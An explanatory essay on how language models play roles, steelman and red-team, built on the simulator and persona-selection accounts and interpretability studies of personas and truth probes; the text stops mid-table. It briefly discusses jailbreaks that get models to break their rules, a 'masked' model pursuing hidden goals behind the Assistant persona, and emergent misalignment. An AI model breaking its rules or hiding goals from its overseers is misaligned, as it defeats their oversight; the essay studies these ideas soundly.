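# Role-play, steelmanning and red-teaming with language models, understood as the simulation of personas

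## What a language model does when it is asked to play a role

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and produces a continuation. Most people meet one as a chat assistant with a steady, courteous manner, and many ask it to drop that manner and answer as somebody else, such as a sceptic, a business rival, Abraham Lincoln or a hostile peer reviewer. This instruction is called a role prompt. It can name a person, a type of person or an archetype (a broad character type such as the trickster, the judge or the prophet). People often combine role prompts with requests for steelmanning or red-teaming. Steelmanning means making the strongest case for a position, whether or not one holds it. Red-teaming means searching a plan, an argument or a system for faults by taking the part of an opponent.

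In each case, the user hopes the model will produce something missing from its default answer, meaning its answer to the same question without a role prompt. Sometimes it does, but sometimes only the voice changes. For example, a model playing a rebel economist may recommend the same policies as a central bank, in shorter sentences. One account of language models, developed between 2022 and 2026, explains both outcomes by the same mechanism. It holds that a model has learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, including its usual assistant persona, and that a role prompt shifts the mixture of speakers it imitates.

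### Predicting the next piece of text

In pre-training, the first of two stages in building a chat assistant, developers run a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to each token that actually came next. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the result as a conditional probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. To generate text, a simple program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps some hundreds of times to produce a chat reply.

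Pre-training produces a base model. It answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation of the text, and another exam question can be just as likely. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a stable manner and rules of conduct. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes how this is done. Developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and a character named the Assistant, have the model write the Assistant's lines, and adjust the model so that helpful and accurate lines become more probable and harmful ones less. A base model can roughly play the assistant even without post-training. In 2021 researchers got one to do so just by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

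The Assistant, as the term is used here, is the speaker that post-training makes the default. Anthropic says in a summary for general readers that the user is talking to a character in an AI-generated story, not to the AI itself. A finished assistant model can still readily go back to continuing documents, as it did before post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue layout, the model continued the line as if it were part of a programming notebook's file, and filled in the rest of the file instead of writing a poem.

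### Why predicting text means modelling speakers

Pre-training doesn't explicitly teach a network about speakers, but the network learns about them because knowing who wrote a text helps predict what comes next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example in which a model has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then randomly samples "sentient". Grammar and general knowledge are no longer enough to continue the sentence. Hardly anybody thinks that rutabagas are sentient, so a plausible continuation depends on what else a person who does think so would believe.

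Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe a different set, B, and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural language model on them, with no labels to show who had written what.

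The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the articles the trained model wrote were mostly coherent. Of these, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and the remaining 36% only an author who believes everything, which is close to the true shares. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state by hand to the average for A articles, the model produced A propositions 89% of the time. The internal state therefore contained an estimate of who was writing, and this estimate guided what the model wrote next.

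Real text is messier than this, and Andreas concedes that real models infer their authors less cleanly, but Radford and colleagues found a comparable result on real data in 2017. They trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, and Andreas recounts that one unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. The unit matched reviewers' ratings with 92% accuracy, although the training had included no ratings. Forcing the unit up made the model write praise, and forcing it down made the model write complaints.

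Andreas argues that if thousands of authors who disagree wrote a model's training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about a disputed proposition. Beliefs belong to whichever author the model is imitating at the moment. For example, a base model has no opinion about seed oils until the surrounding text suggests a speaker.

### Simulator and simulacrum

The pseudonymous writer janus introduced the vocabulary for this in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, earlier writers on AI safety had sorted imagined future systems into agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that models like GPT are instead simulators, which continue text as many different speakers would. A simulacrum is a particular character that the simulator produces in a given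 text. If a simulated flat-earther gets the shape of the planet wrong, the error belongs to that character, and the same model will produce a competent geographer from a different opening paragraph.

Shanahan and colleagues built an account of role-play on this distinction. A conversation with a chat system typically opens with text, hidden from the user, that describes a character and may include sample lines. The model then continues as a person who fits the description would. Each new exchange adds to the text and gradually extends or overrides the description, so the character can drift far from the one its designers intended. The character has beliefs and aims in the way that a character in a play does, while the simulator has none of its own.

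A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules of conduct. Shanahan and colleagues argue that threats or abuse produced this way reflect the unpleasant people in the training text, and that a base model has no "true authentic voice" for a jailbreak to release, even if the output can look like one. The same applies in milder cases, such as when someone tells a model to answer as a fearless truth-teller in the hope of hearing what it privately thinks. The truth-teller's answers are as much a performance as the Assistant's.

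Shanahan and colleagues think a language model is more like an improvising performer than an actor who has studied one scripted part in advance, because the model never settles on a single, fully specified character. At any point, many characters are compatible with the text so far, each with some probability, and every further sentence rules some of them out. The researchers call this a superposition of simulacra. The word "superposition" comes from quantum physics, but here it means only a probability distribution.

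They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player picks the object at the start. They argue that a chat model with no private place to write things down does not pick one, and instead generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, so the set of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on. If the guesser gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits. If the guesser then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which a player who had really thought of an object at the start could not do.

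Later experiments support the view that a model can host a guessing game without committing to an answer. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models host the game and, after four turns, copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fit the letters revealed so far. A host with a word in mind should confirm that word and reject the rest. With only the public conversation to go on, the models did this in 2% to 12% of runs. When the models could keep their private reasoning from one turn to the next, and so had somewhere to record the word, the figure rose to between 82% and 98%.

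A model's answers can also contradict one another, although Shanahan and colleagues supposed in 2023 that they would agree. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five games in which ChatGPT's voice mode had to choose a five-digit number and score guesses at it. In every game it announced that it had chosen a number, but its scores became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game its first six scores left only one possible number, 73685. The experimenters guessed that number, and ChatGPT scored it as having two digits in the right place. Five games on one account are a small sample, and some newer interfaces retain a model's reasoning, where it could store the number it chose.

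Baldelli and colleagues also ran a version much closer to ordinary role-play, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. The four models passed the branching test in 2% to 26% of runs when they had only the public conversation to work from, so the student was usually questioning a patient with no particular disease. Letting the models retain their reasoning helped unevenly, with one passing in 82% of runs and another in only 16%. Most roles are undecided in this way to some degree. When a user asks for a hostile reviewer, the model fills in whatever the text leaves open about the reviewer, including the reviewer's opinions, as it goes, and it may fill them in differently on a second run.

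### The persona selection model

Shanahan and colleagues limited their claims to base models and wrote that it was unclear how far the role-play picture still applies after further training. This leaves a gap, because almost everyone who writes a role prompt sends it to a post-trained model. Marks and colleagues tried to fill that gap in February 2026 with the persona selection model. They do not claim the idea is original, and they credit janus, Andreas and Shanahan, among others, but they add a definite account of how post-training fits into it.

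On one account, a language model learns a distribution over personas in pre-training. A persona is a speaker with recognisable traits, beliefs and manner that the model can enact, and the distribution covers real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then works like evidence in a statistical inference. Each training example shows the Assistant replying to an input, and shifts weight towards hypotheses about the Assistant that make that reply likely and away from those that make it unlikely. For instance, a model that researchers had trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as one would expect if the training had raised the weight of nineteenth-century speakers.

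After post-training, the model still has a distribution over characters, though it is narrower than before and centred on a helpful one. The text of the conversation can still shift this distribution, which is how a role prompt works. If post-training mostly selects and refines, then, as *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out, the base model should already contain all the ingredients of the finished persona, a prediction that can be tested.

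Marks and colleagues do not claim that a model always stays in character, that it plays its characters well, or that post-training teaches it nothing new. Their evidence also leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain. At one extreme, which they call the masked shoggoth, the model is an alien agent that has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a disguise. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

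Another objection is that the Assistant differs from ordinary roles. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that Claude, Anthropic's model, "realizes" the Assistant and does not role-play it. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model, replied that the same network will also write John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, and that it would be odd to say it realizes Kennedy. The essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, which reports the exchange, argues that the two cases differ. An AI that believes it is the Assistant finds the users, Python interpreters and memory files it expects. The Kennedy character cannot phone Jacqueline or sign a cheque, and it knows programming languages that nobody would expect Kennedy to know.

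That seems right as far as it goes, and it gives some reason to expect the Assistant to be harder to dislodge than other personas, since its picture of its own situation is roughly true. But the disagreement is about the Assistant. Both sides agree that the Kennedy character is the model's conception of Kennedy and has none of what the man himself had.

### A role prompt as a change of weights

The view fits in one line of probability theory:

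P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | persona, prompt) × P(persona | prompt)

The sum runs over all the personas the model might enact. The last factor is the weight of a persona once the model has processed the prompt, and the factor before it is the chance that this persona, given this prompt, produces the answer. The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but it is a substantive claim that personas are a good way to divide up what the model does.

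Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, use the same decomposition, but with a continuous range of persona states instead of a list. They call the two parts persona selection and persona realization. They also make the stronger assumption that the description of a role affects the answer only through selection, so its wording has no further effect once the persona is fixed. They offer this as a description of how the model functions, and do not claim that the network contains two separate parts.

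An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows how the formula behaves. A user writes "you are a dissident nutritionist" and then asks a question on which official dietary advice is clear. The conventional answer is the mainstream or official position, whether or not it is correct. Suppose that three personas could plausibly be speaking: a real dissident, meaning a pattern the model learned from dissidents' own writing; a journalist's summary of a dissident; and the Assistant imitating a dissident.

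| Persona | Weight after the role prompt | Chance of the conventional answer | Likelihood of the pasted page | Weight after the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dissident | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Journalist's summary of one | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Assistant imitating one | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

With the role prompt alone, the chance of the conventional answer is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a user who asked for a dissident will get the official advice nearly two times in three. The Assistant's imitation accounts for three quarters of that chance (0.48 of the 0.64).

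Now the user pastes in a page of the dissident's own writing. The fourth column gives the probability that each persona would have produced such a page. For a real page these numbers would be extremely small, but only their ratios matter, and here they are 10 to 2 to 1. Multiplying each old weight by its likelihood gives 0.05, 0.03 and 0.03, and dividing by their sum, 0.11, gives the new weights in the last column. The chance of the conventional answer falls to 0.40 without any new instruction from the user, because the page makes the imitation a poorer explanation of the text so far.

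All three personas can speak in the dissident's voice, so the user can infer very little from an angry tone about which one produced the answer. An unconventional answer is also weaker evidence of the real-dissident pattern than it looks. Before the user adds the page, only a quarter of unconventional answers come from that pattern, and most of the rest come from the journalist or the Assistant departing from the official line for their own reasons. After the user adds the page, the real-dissident pattern's share rises to about two thirds.

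Changing the weights alone cannot bring the chance of the conventional answer below 0.1, however much of the dissident's writing the user supplies, because the model's own version of a dissident gives that answer a tenth of the time. If that version is a poor likeness, giving it more weight only makes the poor likeness appear more often. Zhang and colleagues call it a selection gap when the model enacts the wrong persona for the task, and a realization gap when it enacts the right one badly.

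### What the view predicts for a role, a steelman and a red team

Every persona a model simulates is something it learned from text or put together from the text in front of it. A role prompt therefore selects among learned patterns and gives no access to a real person. A simulated Lincoln draws on Lincoln's letters and speeches, but also on a century and a half of schoolbooks, films and popular quotations about him, and the prompt doesn't require the model to favor his own words. Where Lincoln left no record, the model supplies what a Lincoln-like speaker would probably say. For a living person who isn't well known, such as the user's head of department, the model has little to go on besides what it learned about heads of department in general, unless the user supplies more.

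A model also keeps its limits when it plays a role. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, so it names France, the 2018 winners, as reigning champions. It is playing a well-informed person whose knowledge stops where the model's training did. A simulated finance minister will be out of date in the same way and will sound just as confident.

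Role prompts can still be useful. If the training text contains an argument that the Assistant would normally omit, a role prompt can bring it out by shifting weight towards the people who make that argument. A role can change which of the things a model has learned appear in the answer, but it cannot add information that was in neither the training text nor the prompt.

The speaker of a steelman need not hold the position, and usually the Assistant simply writes on the believers' behalf. The quality of the case should then depend on who wrote the material the model draws on. If believers have defended their view at length, the model can work from their reasons. If most of the text about a view comes from its critics, the model will probably produce the critics' summary without the hostile adjectives, much like the journalist in the example. Fluency does not indicate which of the two the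 user has received. The ideological Turing test is a separate check for this, in which holders of a view try to tell an outsider's statement of it from a believer's.

In red-teaming, a prompt such as "you are a hostile reviewer" makes the model more likely to simulate personas who object. It will produce objections whether or not the plan is any good, so their presence is not evidence about the plan's quality. The model should most readily produce the objections that reviewers write most often, such as that the sample is too small, the budget is optimistic, or the timetable has no slack. It is less likely to raise a fault specific to the plan, unless the prompt contains the details from which a reader could work it out. The model has also been assigned to oppose the plan, as a human devil's advocate is, and no one in the conversation has examined the plan and come to think it will fail.

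## What a role prompt changes inside the model, and what it leaves alone

If a role prompt shifts weight from one learned speaker to another, the shift should show up inside the network as well as in its answers. A language model processes text in layers, and at every token each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them, and several groups did so in 2025 and 2026 while models answered in character. Their results suggest that a role changes who is speaking, how they speak and what they favour, but has much less effect on what the model represents as true.

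### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the personas of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and hive, and had another model write five system prompts (hidden opening texts) for each. They also prepared 240 questions meant to draw different answers from different characters, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each of a role's five prompts gave 1,200 responses per role. For comparison, they collected another 1,200 from each model in its ordinary manner, with either no system prompt or one such as "Respond as yourself".

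A judge model then sorted the responses into three groups: fully in the role, partly in it (the speaker still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes), and not in it at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses, keeping full and partial role-play separate. Each average is a role vector, a single point that represents the network's state while it plays a role such as a bard. Because one role can yield two vectors, they ended up with between 377 and 463, depending on the model.

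Next they ran a principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. Given that the points have thousands of coordinates, the spread was simple. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of it. The first direction was also nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 for every pair. These are the five most extreme roles at each end:

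| Model | Far from the Assistant | Near the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster |
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |

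The column headings come from the next step, in which Lu and colleagues placed the models' default responses on the same map. On the first component, scaled so that the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default is 0.03 from the end with the evaluators and consultants. On the other nine components they checked, it is at least 0.27 from either extreme. So the characters these models play differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average default activation minus the average over fully played roles, and this direction closely matches the first component.

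Post-training does not seem to have created the axis. When Lu and colleagues ran the finished Gemma model's responses through its base model, they got almost the same components. They also had two base models complete the sentence "My job is to" while pushing the models' activations towards the Assistant end. The push led to more completions about therapists and consultants, and fewer about people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human types already in the base model, and that post-training added further associations, such as being an AI. This is roughly what the persona selection model predicts.

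### Roles that sit next to the Assistant

Lu and colleagues picked 50 roles near the Assistant's end, including researcher, debugger and lawyer. They assigned these roles to models and asked questions such as "Who are you?" The models typically accepted the role but kept their usual identity. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. As a debugger, it gave its name as Qwen.

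The researchers then added a vector that pushed the models' activations away from the Assistant. The economist persona now had a birthplace, São Paulo, and the debugger persona was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With a stronger push, the debugger became C-17, who prayed to "the god of the code". At the extreme, Llama and Gemma also produced mystical, theatrical prose.

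Lu and colleagues did not test what their findings imply for prompt writing, so this is an inference. Asking for "a reviewer" or "a consultant" probably changes little inside the model, because those personas are close to its default Assistant persona. The answer should resemble the default answer with a sterner tone.

This conclusion is tentative because the axis is only one direction, and a reviewer may differ from the Assistant along others. The whole persona map accounts for between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies, and Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. A prompt such as "check the statistics in the third section" could therefore change the answer a lot without moving the model along the axis. Also, none of the three models was a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before answering.

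The converse inference, from distance to disagreement, is worse. The trickster and the prophet are far from the Assistant in the table, which shows that the network is in a different state but not that these characters will reach different conclusions. A role vector averages over every token of a response, so archaic vocabulary and theatrical gestures count towards the distance along with opinions.

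### Whether the model believes what the character says

A better test of content is whether a model playing Charles Darwin treats Darwin's mistakes as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran this test on 15 historical personas: ten named people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 claims that are false today but that the persona would have believed, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because both sets are false, a difference in how the model treats them should come from the persona.

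Their main tool was a truth probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements and used it to score the historical statements. Most of the work used Llama 3.3 70B.

A system prompt set out the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. With this prompt, the model answered as the character 100% of the time when asked for its name, birthplace, occupation and similar details. The model adopted the character's outlook less fully. A judge model rated its answers to open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, on a scale from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character), and they averaged 59. After fine-tuning, or further training, on 300 answers in the character's voice, the model scored 86.8 on this scale, with identity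 adoption at 98.4%.

Very little of this showed up in the truth probe's scores. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled them so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. On that scale, fine-tuning raised the scores of falsehoods that the persona believed by only 0.05.

They also tested how firmly the model held to these claims by writing each one into the conversation as the character's last statement and having the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model defended 14.2% of the claims. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the rate rises from lighter methods to heavier ones, and a system prompt is the lightest they used, so a persona that rests on a prompt alone should give way even more often. When they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, the fine-tuned model reasoned consistently with it 34.5% of the time.

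The model often backs down without dropping the character. In one exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues reproduce, the fine-tuned Darwin first asserts that the aether carries light. When challenged, he replies, "I confess I am no physicist", and says he should not have spoken with such certainty. The real Darwin might well have said the same. But a modest Victorian manner doesn't explain the low figure, because the same fine-tuned personas defended claims that are true today 64.9% of the time against the same challenge.

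Two heavier kinds of training provide a comparison. Open Character Training starts from a short written constitution for the character, trains the model to prefer in-character replies to its own, and then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on narrow harmful material, in this case bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. For that model, the researchers tested false claims about historical atrocities and other charged subjects in place of period beliefs. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

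| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Claims defended | Reasoning consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row shows that the probe and the challenge can both detect a large change, which makes the small numbers in the first row more believable. The probe figure in the first row covers only the claims about atrocities, where the shift was largest.

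A system prompt changes the model's internal state. At one middle layer, it lowered the probe's scores for every category of statement, including true ones, so Sturgeon and colleagues rely on contrasts between scores rather than raw scores. Scores fell by 0.91 for falsehoods the persona believed and by 1.88 for matched falsehoods it would have rejected. The drop was smaller for the believed falsehoods in all 15 personas, which shows that the model's internal state does distinguish the character's mistaken beliefs from other falsehoods.

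The model seems to keep what the persona would believe separate from its own modern knowledge of what is true. A separate probe could tell falsehoods the persona would believe from those it would reject with 95.2% accuracy, but it used a direction in the activations almost unrelated to the direction for truth. A system prompt also did not reliably lower the scores of truths the persona would have denied, such as continental drift for Darwin, relative to truths the persona would have accepted.

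This matters most when someone wants a character to reason from a different view of the facts. A model can state the character's premise, then revert to the modern consensus without saying so when it works out the implications. However, the experiment used beliefs now known to be false. The model might behave differently on questions where the evidence is still disputed, because it has no equally firm view to revert to.

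### What a truth probe can and cannot show

A probe finds a pattern in the activations that goes with true statements in its training set, but that pattern may be something other than truth. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probe may track how likely or how coherent a statement sounds. They also concede that claims about the aether are falsehoods that sound plausible, unlike the plain factual statements they trained the probe on.

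Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. Although they gave it no information about truth, the probe separated true statements from false ones by almost two standard deviations on Gemma-3-27B. Evidently, a direction that separates true from false does not always represent truth, and it might partly reflect what the model favours saying.

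The probe also predicts behaviour only loosely. When the fine-tuned historical personas made claims that scored one standard deviation below the mean on the probe, about 7% survived the challenge, compared with about 27% of those scoring one above it. Most of the claims that the probe rated highly still failed.

Behavioural tests have a different weakness. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures of belief cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief, since a good enough role-player would defend the aether too. This casts doubt on the 62.3% for Open Character Training, which might reflect a more committed performance. It matters less for a model that abandons its claim at the first polite question, because that model shows little sign of believing it. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme,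 whose belief tests Sturgeon and colleagues adapted, had already reached the same conclusion about prompts, finding that prompting does not implant genuine beliefs, while training on synthetic documents often does.

A low probe score isn't enough to settle a disagreement between a character and the Assistant. The probe learns what counts as true from statements whose truth or falsity is well known, and the model learns those facts from text. If the text is wrong, the probe will most likely be wrong in the same direction.

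### Preferences, dates and conduct

Roles have a clearer effect on what the model favours. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to score how much each model favoured each task. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations as the default Assistant, and applied it to the same model in other roles.

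If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its accuracy for another persona would be limited by how much the two sets of preferences overlapped. It exceeded that limit for every persona the researchers tried. The hardest case was an openly evil character whose preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15. The probe's predictions correlated with that character's preferences at +0.24, which is weak but has the right sign. When the researchers pushed Gemma's activations along the probe's direction for one task and against it for the other, the share of choices that went to a given task rose from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six personas. The personas appear to share part of a signal that marks an option as good, and a role prompt changes which options activate it.

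Comparing this with the result on Darwin's aether suggests that a prompt changes a character's priorities more readily than its facts. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different models and probes. But it fits the common experience that a model playing a finance director will weigh cost above everything else and still cite the same figures as the Assistant.

A role prompt can still affect factual answers. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) tested how models playing someone who has died respond to questions about a date after that person's death. A model playing the role faithfully would decline to answer. The models often answered anyway, and their answers were less accurate than without the role. Probes traced the loss of accuracy to a shift in how the models represented time.

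How much a role prompt changes also depends on the model. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 30 tests on several models and personas, with separate scores for how firmly a model held the character's identity and how much its behaviour changed. Many combinations of model and persona showed a firm identity with hardly any change in behaviour, and none showed a large change in behaviour without a firm identity. With a short system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.96 on identity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.35. Claude rarely refused the identity questions, but its answers stayed closer to its usual ones.

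Berczi and colleagues measure changes in conduct mostly as drift towards harm, so a Marie Curie persona would score near zero even if it gave unusual advice about laboratory work. Their results also depend on the wording of the tests. One score fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when they replaced a leading question with an open one. The gap between identity and conduct is probably real, but its measured size is unreliable.

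### Whether anything stands behind the persona

Marks and colleagues left open whether the model is a masked agent or a neutral engine, a question they call exhaustiveness. The answer affects how to read a role-played reply. The prompt and the learned characters account for the whole reply if the model is a neutral engine, whereas a masked agent may have edited it.

Gilg and colleagues looked for an agent with its own preferences beneath all the personas. If there were one, probes trained on different personas should all have leaned towards those preferences. They found no clear sign of this, and each probe leaned slightly towards the persona they had trained it on. The study tested only seven personas choosing among everyday tasks, so it would have missed an agent whose goals didn't affect a choice between a maths problem and a short story.

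The research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* compares two hypotheses about how the network's knowledge relates to the character's. Under the first, the network is a predictor that works out what the Qwen3 character would say, and it reproduces the character's errors even when it has the correct information. Under the second, called "just-persona", there is no separate predictor. The network and the character are the same thing, so the character has all of the network's knowledge and uses it.

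To tell them apart, the experimenters wrote about 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen3 holds a particular false belief, for example that lipoic acid does not help a certain enzyme to work, and that the belief is false. They trained the model on these documents and then asked it 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the chemistry. The five test conditions included telling the model that it was Qwen3, telling it that it was Claude, and asking it to role-play Qwen3 as well as it could. A predictor should get the chemistry wrong when answering as Qwen3 and right when answering as Claude.

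The model learned what Qwen3 was supposed to believe and reported it under every prompt. It also gave the false chemistry more often when the prompt called it Qwen3, and most often when the prompt asked for role-play. So far, these results favour the predictor.

But the effect was smaller when the error could hurt someone. In another set of documents, Qwen3 wrongly believed that the toxic gas nickel carbonyl forms only above 200°C, and the model adopted that mistake much less. The effect also varied among harmless errors. The model hardly adopted one of them, and the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space appeared just as often when the model was Claude.

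The experimenters also taught the model facts from 2025 and that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A predictor simulating Qwen3 should then decline to answer questions about those facts. The model cited its cutoff and declined 17% of the time when role-playing Qwen3, 5% or 6% when simply told that it was Qwen3, and 2% when told that it was Claude. The experimenters concluded that Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen3, and they consider the outcome a negative result.

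The experimenters note that the prompt "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to imitate Qwen3. If so, the result is weak evidence of what the network does without instructions, but it is useful for understanding role prompts. A model does not easily play someone who knows less than it does. An explicit instruction to role-play drew out more of the character's errors and ignorance than anything else the experimenters tried, but the model still answered most of the questions that the character should have been unable to answer.

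Putting the documents in the conversation instead of the training data had no such effect. The model could say what Qwen3 believed, but it got the chemistry right under every prompt. The set-up was clumsy, with many documents in one message and the test in the next, and it concerned the model's default character. Still, most users can change only the prompt, and the result suggests that describing a character's beliefs there can teach a model about the character without making it reason as the character would.

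There is no agreed explanation for the reluctance over harmful errors. Perhaps the network running the character has values of its own, as an actor might refuse a line. The Assistant persona may still influence the output, whatever role the prompt assigns. Or the harmful falsehoods may have been less believable than the harmless ones, though the experimenters doubt it.

### Where the persona account falls short

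Taken literally, janus's 2022 picture of language models as simulators describes today's assistants poorly. A pure simulator would not favour any character over another, yet the models Lu and colleagues studied kept saying they were AIs when told they were economists. A pure simulator would also reproduce a character's mistakes whether or not they were dangerous, and Qwen3-32B does not.

A defender of the simulator view can reply that janus was writing about models trained only to predict text, and that the persona selection model is meant to add the effects of post-training. The Gemma comparison supports this reply, since the base model sorted the characters along nearly the same lines as the post-trained one. But if defenders can blame every failed prediction on post-training, the simulator view explains which characters are available and does little to predict which one will answer.

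The truth probes also raise a problem for Andreas's argument that beliefs belong to whichever author the model is imitating. When Llama played Darwin, it kept its modern beliefs and added a record of Darwin's. The conflict is limited, because Andreas was discussing propositions on which writers in the training data disagree, and hardly any modern writer believes in the aether. For settled facts, then, it is better to think of all the characters as drawing on one shared store of knowledge.

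Sturgeon and colleagues produced what may be the clearest confirmation of the idea that a prompt shifts weight between speakers. Instead of a system prompt, they gave the model short biographical questions and answers that never named the person. The model took on the right identity in 0.3% of replies with 4 of these, 25% with 10 and 50% with 32, as a system that accumulates evidence about the speaker should. These are averages, and the rate reached 80% to 100% for some famous people but stayed at zero for more obscure ones, presumably because the model had no such speaker to select.

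The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that it is incomplete for reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever working led to a good result. In the simplest kind of reasoning, a model generates an answer, writes "wait", generates a different one, repeats this a few times and picks the best. To do so, it needs ways to avoid repeating itself, to stop, and to compare each candidate with the question. A persona can influence which candidates come up and which one is chosen, but these mechanisms are shared across personas, and further training keeps improving them.

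The essay is mainly concerned with a future system far more capable than anyone in its training text, with no example of a good character at that level to imitate. One reader objected in a comment that the motives strengthened by post-training would mostly persist as the model grew. The essay's point about machinery already applies when someone asks a reasoning model to play a sceptic. The sceptic searches in the same way as the Assistant and differs only in what it proposes and accepts. The role should matter least where an answer is easy to check, since taste then has little effect on which candidate answer is chosen. The Qwen3 experiment provides a hint of this. The false belief appeared within 500 training steps without written reasoning, but took more than 3,000 to reach the same level with it.

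Training a character into a model has had less predictable results than the persona account would suggest. If training mainly revises the model's estimate of who is speaking, the model should acquire the character's beliefs along with the name and voice. This happened with the archaic bird names and the bad medical advice. However, the historical personas that Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned gave the right identity almost every time, but abandoned most of the character's false claims when challenged and usually failed to reason from them. The persona account offers no way to predict when a model will acquire the beliefs as well as the voice.

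Saying that the training selected an actor playing Darwin, rather than Darwin himself, would reconcile the account with the result, but a character defined so loosely could fit any result. Prompted roles may be just as patchy. A model playing a hostile investor may answer questions about its career flawlessly in character, then go back to the Assistant's judgement when it opens the spreadsheet.

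## Deciding whether the task needs a role at all

A user who mainly wants their spreadsheet checked may not need the model to play a hostile investor. Whether a role helps depends on what it is for, and people use role prompts for four different purposes.

| Job | What counts as success | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a more accurate answer | The answer is right more often than the default answer | The same questions with and without the role, marked against known answers |
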